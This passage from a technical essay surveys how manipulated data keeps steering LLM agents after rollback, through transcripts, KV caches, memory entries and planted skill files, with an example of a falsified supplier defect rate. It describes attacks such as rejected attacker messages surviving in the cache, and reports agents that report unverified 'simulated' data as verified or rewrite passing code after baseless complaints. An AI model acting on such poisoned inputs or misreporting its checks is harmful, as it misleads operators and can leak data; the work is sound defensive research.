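Ammann and colleagues could rule out most transactions because a transaction that never reads account X can't depend on it directly. But a language model computes each new word from its entire prompt, so every step after the purchasing agent opened B's sheet, including the search for the delivery address, had the false 0.8% among its inputs. A strict graph would therefore mark all those steps as tainted, and selective repair would undo as much as a checkpoint restore while requiring more bookkeeping.

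In the survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping all of an agent's work in one shared context makes it impossible to "recover partial progress independently", and they favour dividing the work among several agents. That would also produce a more useful graph. If a sub-agent received only the request to look up the delivery address, the harness could prove from the prompt that it never read B's sheet.

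Retro handled a similar problem with the password file by finding the entry that each login had used. There is no equally reliable way to find which lines of a prompt a model used. The harness can ask the agent to cite its sources, but the agent may cite a source that made no difference or omit one that did. Wang and colleagues rely on citations to decide which steps are affected, but when choosing which of those to re-run, they more cautiously assume that any earlier step could have influenced the final answer.

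The problem is less serious for steps the harness can check. If the agent copied the delivery address from the buyer's records, the harness can compare the two, regardless of what else was in the prompt. It can also re-run a database query or a calculation to check the result. In a coding or data-analysis task, a large share of the steps may be checkable in these ways. A judgement such as "B seems dependable" has no comparable source to check against, so a cautious harness would withdraw every such judgement the agent made after reading the altered sheet.

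The harness also has to control what the model reads during the repair. If it asks for a new ranking but leaves the old comparison in the transcript, the model will read the $9.84 total again. Wang and colleagues keep withdrawn claims out of the prompt until the agent has produced replacements.

### Re-running a step may change it anyway

A language model that samples its words at random may give a different result when rerun on the same input, even when nobody has attacked it, whereas a database transaction normally gives the same result when rerun on the same data.

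The agent may word the same conclusion differently when it repeats a step, which weakens the rule that lets the harness stop early. It might write "B is the cheapest supplier" the first time and "Supplier B has the lowest total cost" the second. If the harness compares the text, it will treat this as a change and re-run everything that followed. It needs to compare the meaning, which is much easier if the agent records its decision as a supplier's name instead of burying it in a paragraph.

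Some of the changes will be real. If each re-run step has a 2% chance of coming out differently for no good reason, and these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such change in 30 steps is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%.$$

An agent that restores an earlier state and repeats 800 steps is almost certain to do something differently. This favours selective repair, which re-runs only the steps that depended on the manipulated result.

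But unlike a restore, selective repair combines old steps with new ones, and the two can conflict. Suppose a coding agent re-runs a step that wrote a function and gives the function a different name. Code that the agent wrote elsewhere still calls the old name, so the repair breaks code that the attack never affected. The harness therefore also has to trace what depends on each new value, and the amount of work to redo can grow during the repair.

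An operator can estimate how much of a change in the agent's decision is due to chance by re-running the affected steps several times with the false value. If the purchasing agent chooses B every time at a defect rate of 0.8%, and C almost every time at 8%, the correction explains the switch. If it sometimes chooses C at 0.8% too, the operator can't tell from a single re-run why the order changed.

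## Does flawed analysis keep steering the agent after its output is undone?

If the operator cancels the order with B and corrects B's data sheet but leaves the transcript unchanged, the agent still has its old comparison, in which B costs $9.84. Undoing the output is enough if the agent makes a new comparison for the next request. If it reuses the old one, the operator also has to restore a checkpoint or repair the affected steps.

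No published experiment seems to cover exactly this case, but several come close.

### Old mistakes lead to new ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a very simple task. Each model received a list of common words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as new words came in. The researchers then wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy on the 100th turn. They scored only whether the model updated its total correctly, so an earlier mistake didn't count again.

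Models became less accurate as the history contained more errors. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were almost perfect after an error-free history. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the history helped.

However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason privately before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors didn't lower accuracy.

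Ignoring old answers works if the original data is correct, as it was in this experiment. In the supplier example, however, the false 0.8% is in the transcript as a tool result, so an agent that ignores its earlier conclusions and redoes all the arithmetic will get $9.84 again. To correct the error, it has to reopen B's data sheet, but nothing in the transcript gives it a reason to.

Small models may also copy a failed action just because its text is in their context. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a record of a failed tool call, including its error message, made every model tested more likely to repeat the call. The paper does not establish whether this also happens in the largest models.

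### A wrong step and a wrong conclusion

Two experiments on reasoning models seem to contradict each other. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted bad reasoning at the start of a model's private reasoning and let the model continue. They tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on maths, science and coding questions. Some of the inserted passages were a weaker model's wrong attempts at the same question, and others dealt with a different question.

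Every kind of bad reasoning lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% relative to its normal level. Telling the models to look for and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" right after the bad passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage contained a wrong solution or solved a slightly different question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

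von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, got much better results. They took correct reasoning from nine open-weight models, changed it at one of five points, and had the same model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the beginning of an unrelated argument. In most cases, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight attempts. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more damage. Recovery was expensive, because irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than three times as long.

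Both groups tested R1-based models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference. The amount of bad reasoning is a better explanation. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed a single step in a sound argument, while Yang, Lee and colleagues often supplied a whole argument that ended in a wrong answer. The purchasing agent's transcript is closer to the second case because it contains a complete comparison and a decision.

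The problems were also easier to recheck than a defect rate. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so each model could in principle find the right answer again by reasoning alone. The purchasing agent can't work out how many of B's parts are defective that way.

Newer models are better at finding faulty steps when asked to. In von Recum and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake in 91% of multistep arithmetic solutions, and GPT-4 did so in 44%. This ability should help with flawed reasoning, but much less when the reasoning is sound and the data is false.

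### Agents that inherit a failed attempt

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which agents take over tasks that another agent has failed. Letta, a company that builds long-running agents, had GPT-4o mini attempt command-line tasks and kept the runs that failed. Stronger models then started from what those runs left behind and completed 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark when they started fresh.

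Some of this drop may come from the choice of tasks, because the ones GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than average. Letta's comparison of three starting points avoids this problem. Agents did best when they inherited only the changed environment, worse when they also got a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when they got the full list. Seeing the earlier actions therefore hurt performance beyond the damage to the files.

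Recovering from a failed attempt also seems to be a separate skill from solving a task from a fresh start. Claude 4 Sonnet did best from a fresh start but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 came first in recovery despite a below-average score from a fresh start. All these models are now more than a year old, and a newer one, GPT-5.4, gave a different result on a later version of the same benchmark. In the tests of AgentRewind, it did better when it carried on after a failure than when it returned to the beginning each time, presumably because much of the earlier work was still useful.

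Agents often correct their own accidental errors too. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs and found that the agents recovered from 725 without help, often within a few steps. Three models recovered from 55% of their errors on desktop tasks, and GPT-5 recovered from 33% on websites, though the website recoveries may have been harder to confirm because those records had no screenshots. In a typical case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and noticed at the next step.

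Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* reports that agents recovered from 95.0% of their errors in coding runs that passed. That figure is partly circular because an agent usually can't pass without fixing its serious errors.

An agent's false belief may have no visible effect until much later, whereas a misplaced airport code shows on the screen. In the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents that ran into trouble often made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so they got stuck again. In 19 of the 95 runs, an agent explicitly acknowledged evidence against the error and continued anyway. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

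### Undoing an action without telling the agent

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing an output-level undo on recent models in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They paused an agent in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, just after it had successfully changed some data, for example by sending an email. They then made several copies of the paused run. In some, they restored the data but left the success message in the transcript. An operator who cancels an order and leaves the transcript alone creates the same mismatch.

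In other copies, they replaced that message with one that reported a failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each copy, 1,040 times in total. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

| Transcript | Change undone | Change still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

After a change was undone, agents did 17 percentage points worse if the transcript still reported success than if it accurately reported failure. The accurate message clearly helped six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues eventually tested, and seven by a looser statistical standard. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, so some of its benefit may come from that detail.

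When the transcript reported success, agents repeated the action in 53% of runs if the change had been undone and in 10% if it was still in place. Repeating it was correct here because the change was a legitimate part of the task. In the supplier example, an agent that did the same would place the order with B again.

### What a warning adds

An operator can at least record that the order was cancelled, and can also explain why. Pakhomov and colleagues tested explanations in a second experiment, in which an agent looked up values and entered them in a grid such as a weekly plan. They took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They left that value in place and had the same two models continue from four versions of the transcript. The score was the share of the next few outstanding entries, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

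| Version of the transcript | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| With a note that contains no useful information | 50.6% |
| With a note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The truthful note helped considerably. Rewriting the transcript to hide the mistake was worse than leaving the transcript alone, because the wrong value was still in the grid and the agent no longer had any sign of it. An operator who wants to clean up the transcript should therefore first correct any errors that remain outside it.

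In a further test, Pakhomov and colleagues flagged the wrong value without supplying the right one, and found no clear effect. Flagging may therefore not help an operator who knows that B's sheet is false but doesn't know the true defect rate. Removing the false figure may be better in that case. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that received misleading search results did far worse than agents that received none, even when the search tool was very good.

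About three-quarters of the truthful note's benefit came from the one value it named. The other entries didn't necessarily depend on that value, so the experiment can't show whether a warned agent traces the consequences of an error. The purchasing agent would have to trace them, because a warning about B's sheet is useful only if the agent also realises it should open C's.

*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests this ability more directly. The prompt lists planned actions and the facts or permissions that each one depends on. The model is then told that one of those facts or permissions no longer holds, and has to suspend only the affected actions. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have. Training the smallest one on examples raised its share of correct decisions from about half to between 83% and 92%. The failure may therefore come from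 too little training on this task, and much larger models may not have it.

Warnings can also create new errors. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models told to correct misinformation in a question still followed it 31% of the time. In one set of results, the instruction raised the rate of attempted corrections from 2% to 52%, but nearly all the added corrections were wrong, and accuracy fell from 47% to 39%.

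More recent agents can also overreact. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose code passed all 153 tests. After a complaint that identified no fault, the agent rewrote the code, and three of the tests then failed. Agents made far fewer such reversals if they wrote down their main claims, evidence and confidence before reading the complaint. Writing the same record afterwards helped very little. An attacker could exploit this tendency to overreact by sending a false warning about an honest supplier.

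The way the harness delivers a message also matters. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an unrecoverable error in 100% of cases with one form of error notice and in 2% with another. The models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) corrected fewer than 40% of their errors even when told where the errors were, but statements of uncertainty inserted into their reasoning steered them away from wrong paths. One failed warning is therefore weak evidence that warnings don't work in general.

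Still, in tests of ChronoMem, a small model answered more accurately after a memory rollback than after an instruction to behave as if one had happened.

### Manipulation designed to persuade

Nearly all this evidence concerns accidents, or errors that researchers planted without trying to make them convincing. Neither Sinha and colleagues' wrong totals nor GPT-4o mini's failed runs were designed to withstand checking. Pakhomov and colleagues state that their results do not establish an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

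A competent attacker would anticipate the operator's warning and give the agent a reason to dismiss it. B's altered sheet could claim that an independent laboratory had confirmed the 0.8% figure and that a competitor was spreading false reports of a higher one. Those claims would already be in the transcript when the warning arrived.

*DeepRewind* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It starts GPT-4o research agents with planted evidence, some of it contradictory, and measures how often they avoid adopting the planted claims before finding independent support. Planted evidence made an ordinary research agent worse in every condition. A version that could roll back premature conclusions resisted the claims 29.5 percentage points more often on average. GPT-4o is an old model, and the test measures whether an agent adopts a false claim early on, not whether the claim still affects it after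 someone undoes the result.

Yang, Lee and colleagues also tested a deliberate attack that used instructions instead of false data. They inserted a harmful request, worded like the model's own thoughts, into a model's private reasoning. In all three model families they tested, the smallest model resisted best. When they put a similar attack in the user's message to the R1-based models, the larger ones resisted better. A model that is good at rejecting suspicious text from outside may therefore be worse at rejecting text that looks like its own. After a successful manipulation, an agent's transcript is full of conclusions the agent wrote itself, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate its wording.

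Von Recum and colleagues also tried to mislead models with wrong steps and invented facts, but the models usually recovered. The models could solve the test problems without outside information. None of these studies combines false data, an attacker who argues for it, an undo and a later decision.

### Why conclusions outlast their evidence

A language model continues its prompt in a way that its training has made likely. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is why errors lead to more errors, since the ability that lets a model learn from good examples in its prompt also makes it continue a bad pattern. If the transcript includes the claim that B is cheapest, the agent will probably act on it. The agent could reopen the data sheet instead, but this is less likely because the claim appears in the transcript as settled.

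Some evidence suggests that models give more weight to a stated conclusion than to its support. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models reading an argument tend to follow its final answer, and that models used as judges tend to confirm an answer without checking the steps. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests three small models that had already accepted a false claim. When the next message repeated a false claim but included verified evidence against it, the models answered correctly in only 24 of 115 cases.

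An agent's doubt about a conclusion may also not appear in the transcript. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity. It would rank a correct piece of reasoning above an incorrect one about 95% of the time. Yet the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.87 when they were right. An agent that later rereads its own comparison will find almost the same stated confidence whether the comparison was right or wrong.

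Von Recum and colleagues found that short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were important for recovery. When they had another model paraphrase the reasoning, much of the doubt disappeared and accuracy fell. Compaction also rewrites an agent's reasoning and could have the same effect, though they didn't test this.

If this explanation is right, a warning should work when it makes the agent go back to the evidence. That doesn't fit well with a result from Pakhomov and colleagues, who flagged a wrong value without giving the right one. The flag had no clear effect, even though the agent could have looked the value up again.

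### Four continuations of one manipulated run

A researcher could settle the question by letting a purchasing agent order from B based on the false sheet, canceling the order, and comparing the agent's behavior under four conditions.

| Condition | What the agent's transcript contains |
|---|---|
| Output undone | The full original run and a record of the cancellation |
| Undone with a warning | The same, and a message that someone altered B's sheet |
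| Analysis removed | The run without the false figure or anything the agent concluded from it |
| Clean run | A run in which B's sheet gave the true 8% from the start |

The outside world has to be the same in all four. The researcher would correct B's sheet and cancel the clean agent's order from C, so that every agent starts without an order. If the sheet stayed false, even an agent with a clean transcript could be misled again. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), for instance, a false detail kept reappearing in new articles after it was removed from earlier ones, because other source material still contained it. Long-term memory should also start empty, since *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how agents can relapse through stored experience.

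Each agent would then get the same new requests, such as another order for the same parts, a recommendation for a colleague, and an unrelated task as a control. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the agent follows the manipulated conclusion, for example by choosing B. The influence that remains under each condition is

$$\Delta_{\text{undone}} = q_{\text{undone}} - q_{\text{clean}}, \quad \Delta_{\text{warned}} = q_{\text{warned}} - q_{\text{clean}}, \quad \Delta_{\text{removed}} = q_{\text{removed}} - q_{\text{clean}}.$$

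The clean run is necessary because an agent may give the expected answer regardless of its evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests that reversed the data behind a question. Agents followed the new data in only 61% of runs and still gave the original answer in 30%.

Detecting a small difference requires many runs. If clean agents chose B 5% of the time and warned agents 20%, the researcher would need about 75 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If warned agents chose B only 10% of the time, the researcher would need about 430 per condition. These runs should cover many different tasks, because hundreds of continuations of one order would mostly show how agents handle that order.

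The researcher should also replace the deleted analysis with neutral text of similar length, because a shorter transcript might by itself improve the agent's decisions. The warning should have two versions, with and without the true defect rate. Some agents with a clean history should get a false warning, to measure how often warnings spoil good work. The researcher should run the whole experiment twice, once with an accidental typing error in B's sheet and once with the same figure in a sheet that an attacker has written to be convincing. The difference between the two results would measure the effect of persuasion, which the existing studies have barely examined.

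If $\Delta_{\text{warned}}$ stays within a small preset margin, even after persuasive manipulation, an operator can cancel the order, send a warning and keep the transcript. If only $\Delta_{\text{removed}}$ stays within the margin, the operator also needs to delete the analysis. If agents still favour B after the researcher deletes every visible trace of the false comparison, the manipulated result must be influencing them through something other than the text.

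## Does deleting a step remove its influence?

Restoring a checkpoint and repairing selected steps both work only if a manipulated result stops affecting the agent once it is deleted from the transcript. The result may still affect the agent through the KV cache, which holds the model's computations on the deleted text in a form an operator can't read. It may also do so through summaries, memory entries and workspace files, which are readable but can preserve a conclusion after its evidence is gone.

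### A rejected message that stays in the cache

Zhang and Yang define a clean rollback by comparing the agent's cache with one rebuilt from the remaining transcript. They also tested what happens when the cache isn't rebuilt. In their test, an agent had to send a confidential report, and its instructions named the finance desk as the approved recipient. Partway through, it received a message naming an attacker's address instead. The application rejected this message, deleted it from the transcript, and told the agent to choose a recipient and send the report.

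The message arrived as a retrieved document, a tool result or a note from the user. Its wording ranged from a neutral statement of who the recipient was to an order that overrode earlier instructions. Combining the three sources and three wordings with seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) gave 63 cases.

If the agent chose the attacker, the cause might have been rejected text left in the prompt. To rule this out, Zhang and Yang gave the model exactly the same final tokens in two runs and changed only the cache. One cache still included the rejected message, and they rebuilt the other from the cleaned transcript. For comparison, they also ran the model with the message left in the text, and with a full restart.

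| What the model worked from | Reports sent to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Message deleted from the transcript, old cache kept | 25 of 63 |
| Message still in the text | 25 of 63 |
| Message deleted, cache rebuilt | 0 of 63 |
| Full restart from the cleaned transcript | 0 of 63 |

The first two conditions gave the same result in every case. Deleting the message from the transcript made no difference as long as the old cache remained.

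Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each sent the report to the attacker in all nine of their cases. Granite-3.3-8B did so in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one, while the other three models never did. The attack also worked without a command, as the neutral statement misdirected the report in 7 of 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for the order. This matters because false data contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

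The old cache was longer than the rebuilt one, so its length might have caused the difference. To test this, Zhang and Yang replaced only the attacker's name in the rejected message with the same number of neutral tokens. The cache stayed the same length, but none of the 25 misdirected reports went to the attacker, so the content of the deleted message caused the difference.

The effect extends beyond choosing a recipient. When Zhang and Yang repeated the test with messages, payments, emails, file deletions and uploads of login credentials, the old cache changed the agent's action in 128 of 180 cases across the four susceptible models. The effect also persisted when Phi-3.5-mini sampled its tokens randomly. The model chose the attacker in 358 of 360 runs with the old cache and in none with a rebuilt one.

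### Rolling back with LangGraph, or with a warning

A framework's own rollback function may not remove a message's influence. LangGraph can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint, and Zhang and Yang used that function to reject the message. They confirmed that LangGraph had removed the message from its saved state, then let the agent continue with its existing cache. The report still went to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases across five models.

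LangGraph worked as documented. It restores the transcript but has no documented guarantee about the cache, which belongs to separate software. The fault comes from combining LangGraph with that software, so a developer who inspects either one alone will find nothing wrong.

Zhang and Yang told the agents to ignore anything from a rejected branch when choosing the recipient, which reduced misdirected reports from 25 to 14 of 45. The number fell from nine to two for Phi-3.5-mini and from six to two for Granite-3.3-8B, but GLM-4-9B still chose the attacker every time. Nothing in the cache marks which computations came from rejected text, so the model has no reliable way to follow the instruction.

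Three repairs did work: rebuilding the cache from the cleaned transcript, cutting it off just before the rejected message, and restoring a copy saved before the message arrived. In the 36 cases where Zhang and Yang compared all three, none of the reports went to the attacker. Each repair affects only one session, which limits the delay. Zhang and Yang estimate that on a server with 64 users, rebuilding one session's cache adds about 0.1 seconds of delay, while clearing everyone's cache adds about 6.5 seconds in total.

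### Which agents are exposed

An agent's exposure depends on how its software selects cached computations to reuse. Some applications keep a handle, a direct reference to one session's cache, and add each new message to it. Deleting text from the transcript doesn't affect the handle. Hugging Face documents this method for multi-turn conversations in its Transformers library, and Zhang and Yang reproduced the attack with it.

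Other software, including the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang, looks up cached computations by the text of the incoming request. A request that no longer contains the rejected message can't match computations that include it, so these programs are not exposed. The same is true of llama.cpp, another serving program, unless an application deliberately saves a session's cache and restores it after the rollback.

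An operator who runs vLLM and sends the full transcript with every request can therefore ignore this problem. The figure of 25 in 63 measures how some models behave when the old cache remains, not how many deployed agents are at risk. The models were also fairly small, with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters.

Zhang and Yang list the internal caches of commercial providers as unknown. According to Bolin's description, Codex reuses its cache only when there is an exact match, which should protect it from a deleted step's influence, but customers can't inspect the cache to check.

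### Influence that has spread to later text

In Zhang and Yang's audit, the rejected message was the last thing in the cache before the rollback, so the software could remove it by cutting the cache off there. In the supplier example, B's data sheet is in the middle of the transcript, and the delivery address comes after it. Selective repair would keep the address, and an operator might also want to keep its cached computations, but the model produced those after reading the false defect rate.

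Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested whether such computations matter. The prompt contained a rule that the agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", followed by the order's status and more text. Changing the status from "pending" to "shipped" changes the right action from cancelling to refusing. Li updated only the cached computations for the status, not those for the later text, and measured how far the model's decision moved. On Li's scale, 0 means the model decided as if the status had never changed, and 1 means it decided as if it had read the new prompt from scratch.

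The score was about −0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and close to 0 for most other models, so these models still acted on a status that was no longer in the prompt. When Li also recomputed everything after the status, the score was 1.

According to Li, a model already draws conclusions while it reads the prompt and stores them in its computations for later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Li calls these conclusions "notes". When the model has to decide, it relies on the notes and hardly uses the original status.

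Li ruled out the simpler explanation that the later computations contain a copy of the status. Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct action. Copying the later computations from the changed prompt into the original one reversed the model's decision, while copying only the computations for the changed word had no effect. In another test, Li inserted notes from a prompt with the opposite conclusion, and the model followed them even though they contradicted the status in its own prompt.

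If an operator edited "0.8%" out of the purchasing agent's cache, the conclusion that B is cheapest could therefore remain in the computations for a full stop several lines later, where a text search would not find it.

However, when an 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing before it decided, updating the status alone was enough, because the model reread it. Many current agents reason this way. Without written reasoning, Li could still fix the decision by adding a short correction at the end of the prompt. Simply giving the new value worked almost perfectly, but telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the safe action to 0.81.

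This fits Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that a note helps when it includes the right value. But Li's decisions followed directly from one rule and one fact, while the purchasing agent would have to redo several steps.

### Editing a cache without recomputing it

The reliable way to remove what the cache retains from deleted text is to recompute the cache for everything after the deletion. Software that reuses its cache only up to the first change in a request does this automatically. Recomputing can be slow if a lot of text follows the deletion, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

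Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, divide a prompt into the text before the deletion $p$, the deleted text $e$ and the later text $s$. Let $K(p,s)$ be the cache the model would produce by reading the prompt without $e$. KVEraser builds a cheaper cache $\hat{K}$ such that

$$P(a \mid \hat{K}, u) \approx P(a \mid K(p,s), u)$$

for every likely answer $a$ to a later request $u$. It leaves the computations for $s$ unchanged, although $e$ influenced them. In place of the computations for $e$, it inserts artificial ones that counteract this influence. A small add-on to the model generates them, after training on examples in which the right behaviour is known.

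Li, Liu and colleagues tested this with the model Qwen3-8B on 822 questions and 100 tool choices. The model got all of them right until a misleading passage or a malicious skill file entered its prompt. A skill file contains instructions for a particular kind of task, and the malicious ones directed the model to the wrong tool. The table shows how often the model was still wrong after each attempt to remove the bad text.

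| Method | Wrong answers (misleading passage) | Wrong tools (malicious skill file) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the bad text's cached computations | 40% | 72% |
| Tell the model to ignore the bad text | 76% | 38% |
| Recompute the first 15% of the later text | 20% | 58% |
| Recompute 15% near the end | 40% | 45% |
| KVEraser | 11% | 14% |

Recomputing all the later text gave better results than any of these methods, but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser on the questions and 10.7 times as long on the tool choices. As the prompt grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, KVEraser's running time rose by 30%, while that of full recomputation rose 17.6-fold.

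KVEraser is the best of the shortcuts, but it isn't reliable enough after an attack. In all 14 of its tool-choice failures, the model picked the attacker's tool. About half of its wrong answers to the questions relied on the misleading passage. KVEraser also handles only one continuous passage, which someone has to locate first.

These tests were easier than a real rollback in one respect, because the bad passage had not changed the later text. Recomputing the cache for that text therefore produced a clean result. An agent's transcript also contains text that the agent wrote because of the bad passage, such as the comparison in which B costs $9.84. The operator has to remove or redo that text before recomputing the cache.

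*Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) lets the harness choose how thoroughly to delete text. The harness specifies which text to remove, what to replace it with, and one of two modes. The default mode keeps the cached computations for all later text and only adjusts their positions. The other mode, FORGET, recomputes them.

In a small test, Ma and colleagues put the calculation 25 + 9 = 34 in a prompt, replaced it with the word "[truncated]" and asked for the result. The model still answered 34 in the default mode, but answered 0 when it read the shortened prompt from scratch.

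The default mode keeps the influence of deleted text by design, because an agent that needs to shorten its prompt benefits if the model can still use what it learned from that text. After an attack, this means the manipulation still influences the model even though it no longer appears in the transcript. Ma and colleagues therefore intend FORGET for sensitive data and for tool errors that could mislead the agent. In their tests with prompts of about 17,000 tokens, the default mode saved at most 241 milliseconds, or about 4%, so an operator cleaning up after an attack has little reason to risk using it.

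Ma and colleagues also compared commercial providers' controls, none of which lets a customer edit a cache in place. They classify Anthropic's tool-result clearing as a deletion after which the server reprocesses the remaining text. If that is right, clearing B's data sheet would also remove the notes that the model made from it.

### Summaries and memories without a source

A rebuilt cache will still reflect any false claims left in the text it is built from. If a summary or memory entry includes the claim that B is reliable, the model will read it again and make new notes from it.

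Memory software can make such a claim look stronger than it was. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how software that extracts facts from conversations turned a casual, hedged remark into a confident statement with a date. An agent acted on the statement and gave someone unauthorised access. The agent couldn't check how certain the original remark had been because the remark was no longer available.

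In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of loss happens. They created 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In the first conversation of each pair, the user states something directly, such as where they live, while in the second the same claim comes from a source that can't settle the matter, such as a third party's report. Memory software then condensed both conversations into entries, and another model judged whether the entry from the second conversation still showed the limits of its source. They call the loss of these limits authority collapse.

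Shah and Kathrotia's figure of 48 in 49 comes from these tests. The one combination of memory method and model that was an exception was so only because it stored none of the doubtful claims. The average rates are more informative. The software stored 26.0% of the doubtful claims and stored 17.8% of them without their limits, so it dropped the limits from about two-thirds of the doubtful claims it kept.

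When Zhan and colleagues forced the software to keep doubtful claims, 55.8% of them lost their qualifications. Also telling the software to preserve who had made each claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it reduced this to 9.9%.

When agents received an entry that had lost its limits and a task that depended on it, they took an unauthorised action 50.3% of the time. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, the rate was 16.9%. Adding a label that showed each entry's authority reduced this rate to zero, and agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

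A label such as "tool result" helps an operator judge how far to trust an entry, but a rollback also requires knowing which tool result the entry came from. Zhan and colleagues' labeling software finds the message that best supports each entry before labeling it. If it also stored a link to that message, an operator could find the entries that came directly from B's data sheet. The entry "B is reliable and cheapest" would probably link to the agent's own comparison, so the operator would have to follow a second link from there to the sheet.

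Compaction can also drop the user's restrictions. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which summaries kept only 17% of them on average. A summary could therefore keep the claim about B and lose an instruction to verify every supplier's defect rate. Replacing old tool results with placeholders avoids this because it leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged.

### Corrections that don't change the memory

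Someone who notices that an agent has a false belief will often just tell it so. The agent may accept the correction and later return to the false belief, because the correction is only in the conversation and the memory entry hasn't changed.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested this with memory entries about which tool to use. They took 36 real tools from each of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and created a safe and a risky version of every tool. They then got agents using GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to store a preference for the risky version, and gave them ordinary tasks.

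Even with an empty conversation history, agents with the bad entry in memory chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of cases. Agents with no added memory, or with a harmless entry, never did. In a separate test, the agents received explicit instructions to correct their behaviour while the bad entry stayed in memory, and the attack still succeeded in 100% of trials, with every model in both frameworks. Xu and colleagues conclude that a correction in words doesn't last if the stored entry remains.

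A rate of 100% probably overstates the danger in the supplier example, because the entries in this experiment were standing orders to use a particular tool. An agent might more readily give up a factual claim such as "B is reliable". Still, an operator who can edit the memory should do so instead of relying on a correction, and the tests of ChronoMem also support this.

An operator should also clean the session history before the memory. If the operator deletes the memory entry but leaves the old conversation in the session history, the memory software may process that conversation later and write the same entry again. Shah and Kathrotia recommend removing or marking rejected turns in the session history so that the harness can't reload them.

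### Planted files in the workspace

An attacker can also place text in a file that the harness loads automatically, such as a rule file or a skill file. The attacker might offer the file as a useful download, or a manipulated result might lead the agent to write it. Every new session that loads the file then starts with the attacker's text in its prompt, even if the operator has cleaned the transcript, the cache and the memory.

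The malicious skill files in the KVEraser tests included false notices that a tool had moved or been replaced by another. These notices look like routine maintenance, so a person reading through the workspace could easily miss them.

Restoring the workspace from a checkpoint removes files the agent wrote after the checkpoint but keeps those that were already there. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness record a hash of every rule file it loads. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. An operator can compare hashes to find which sessions loaded an altered file, without asking a model to judge the file. Comparing hashes doesn't help if the file was malicious from the start.

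A rule that forbids the agent to edit these files offers limited protection, because the harness may not enforce it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of rule files in which the harness had no matching control for 84% to 96% of the security rules. The agent received those rules only as text, so nothing would have stopped it from breaking them.

### An audit for every store

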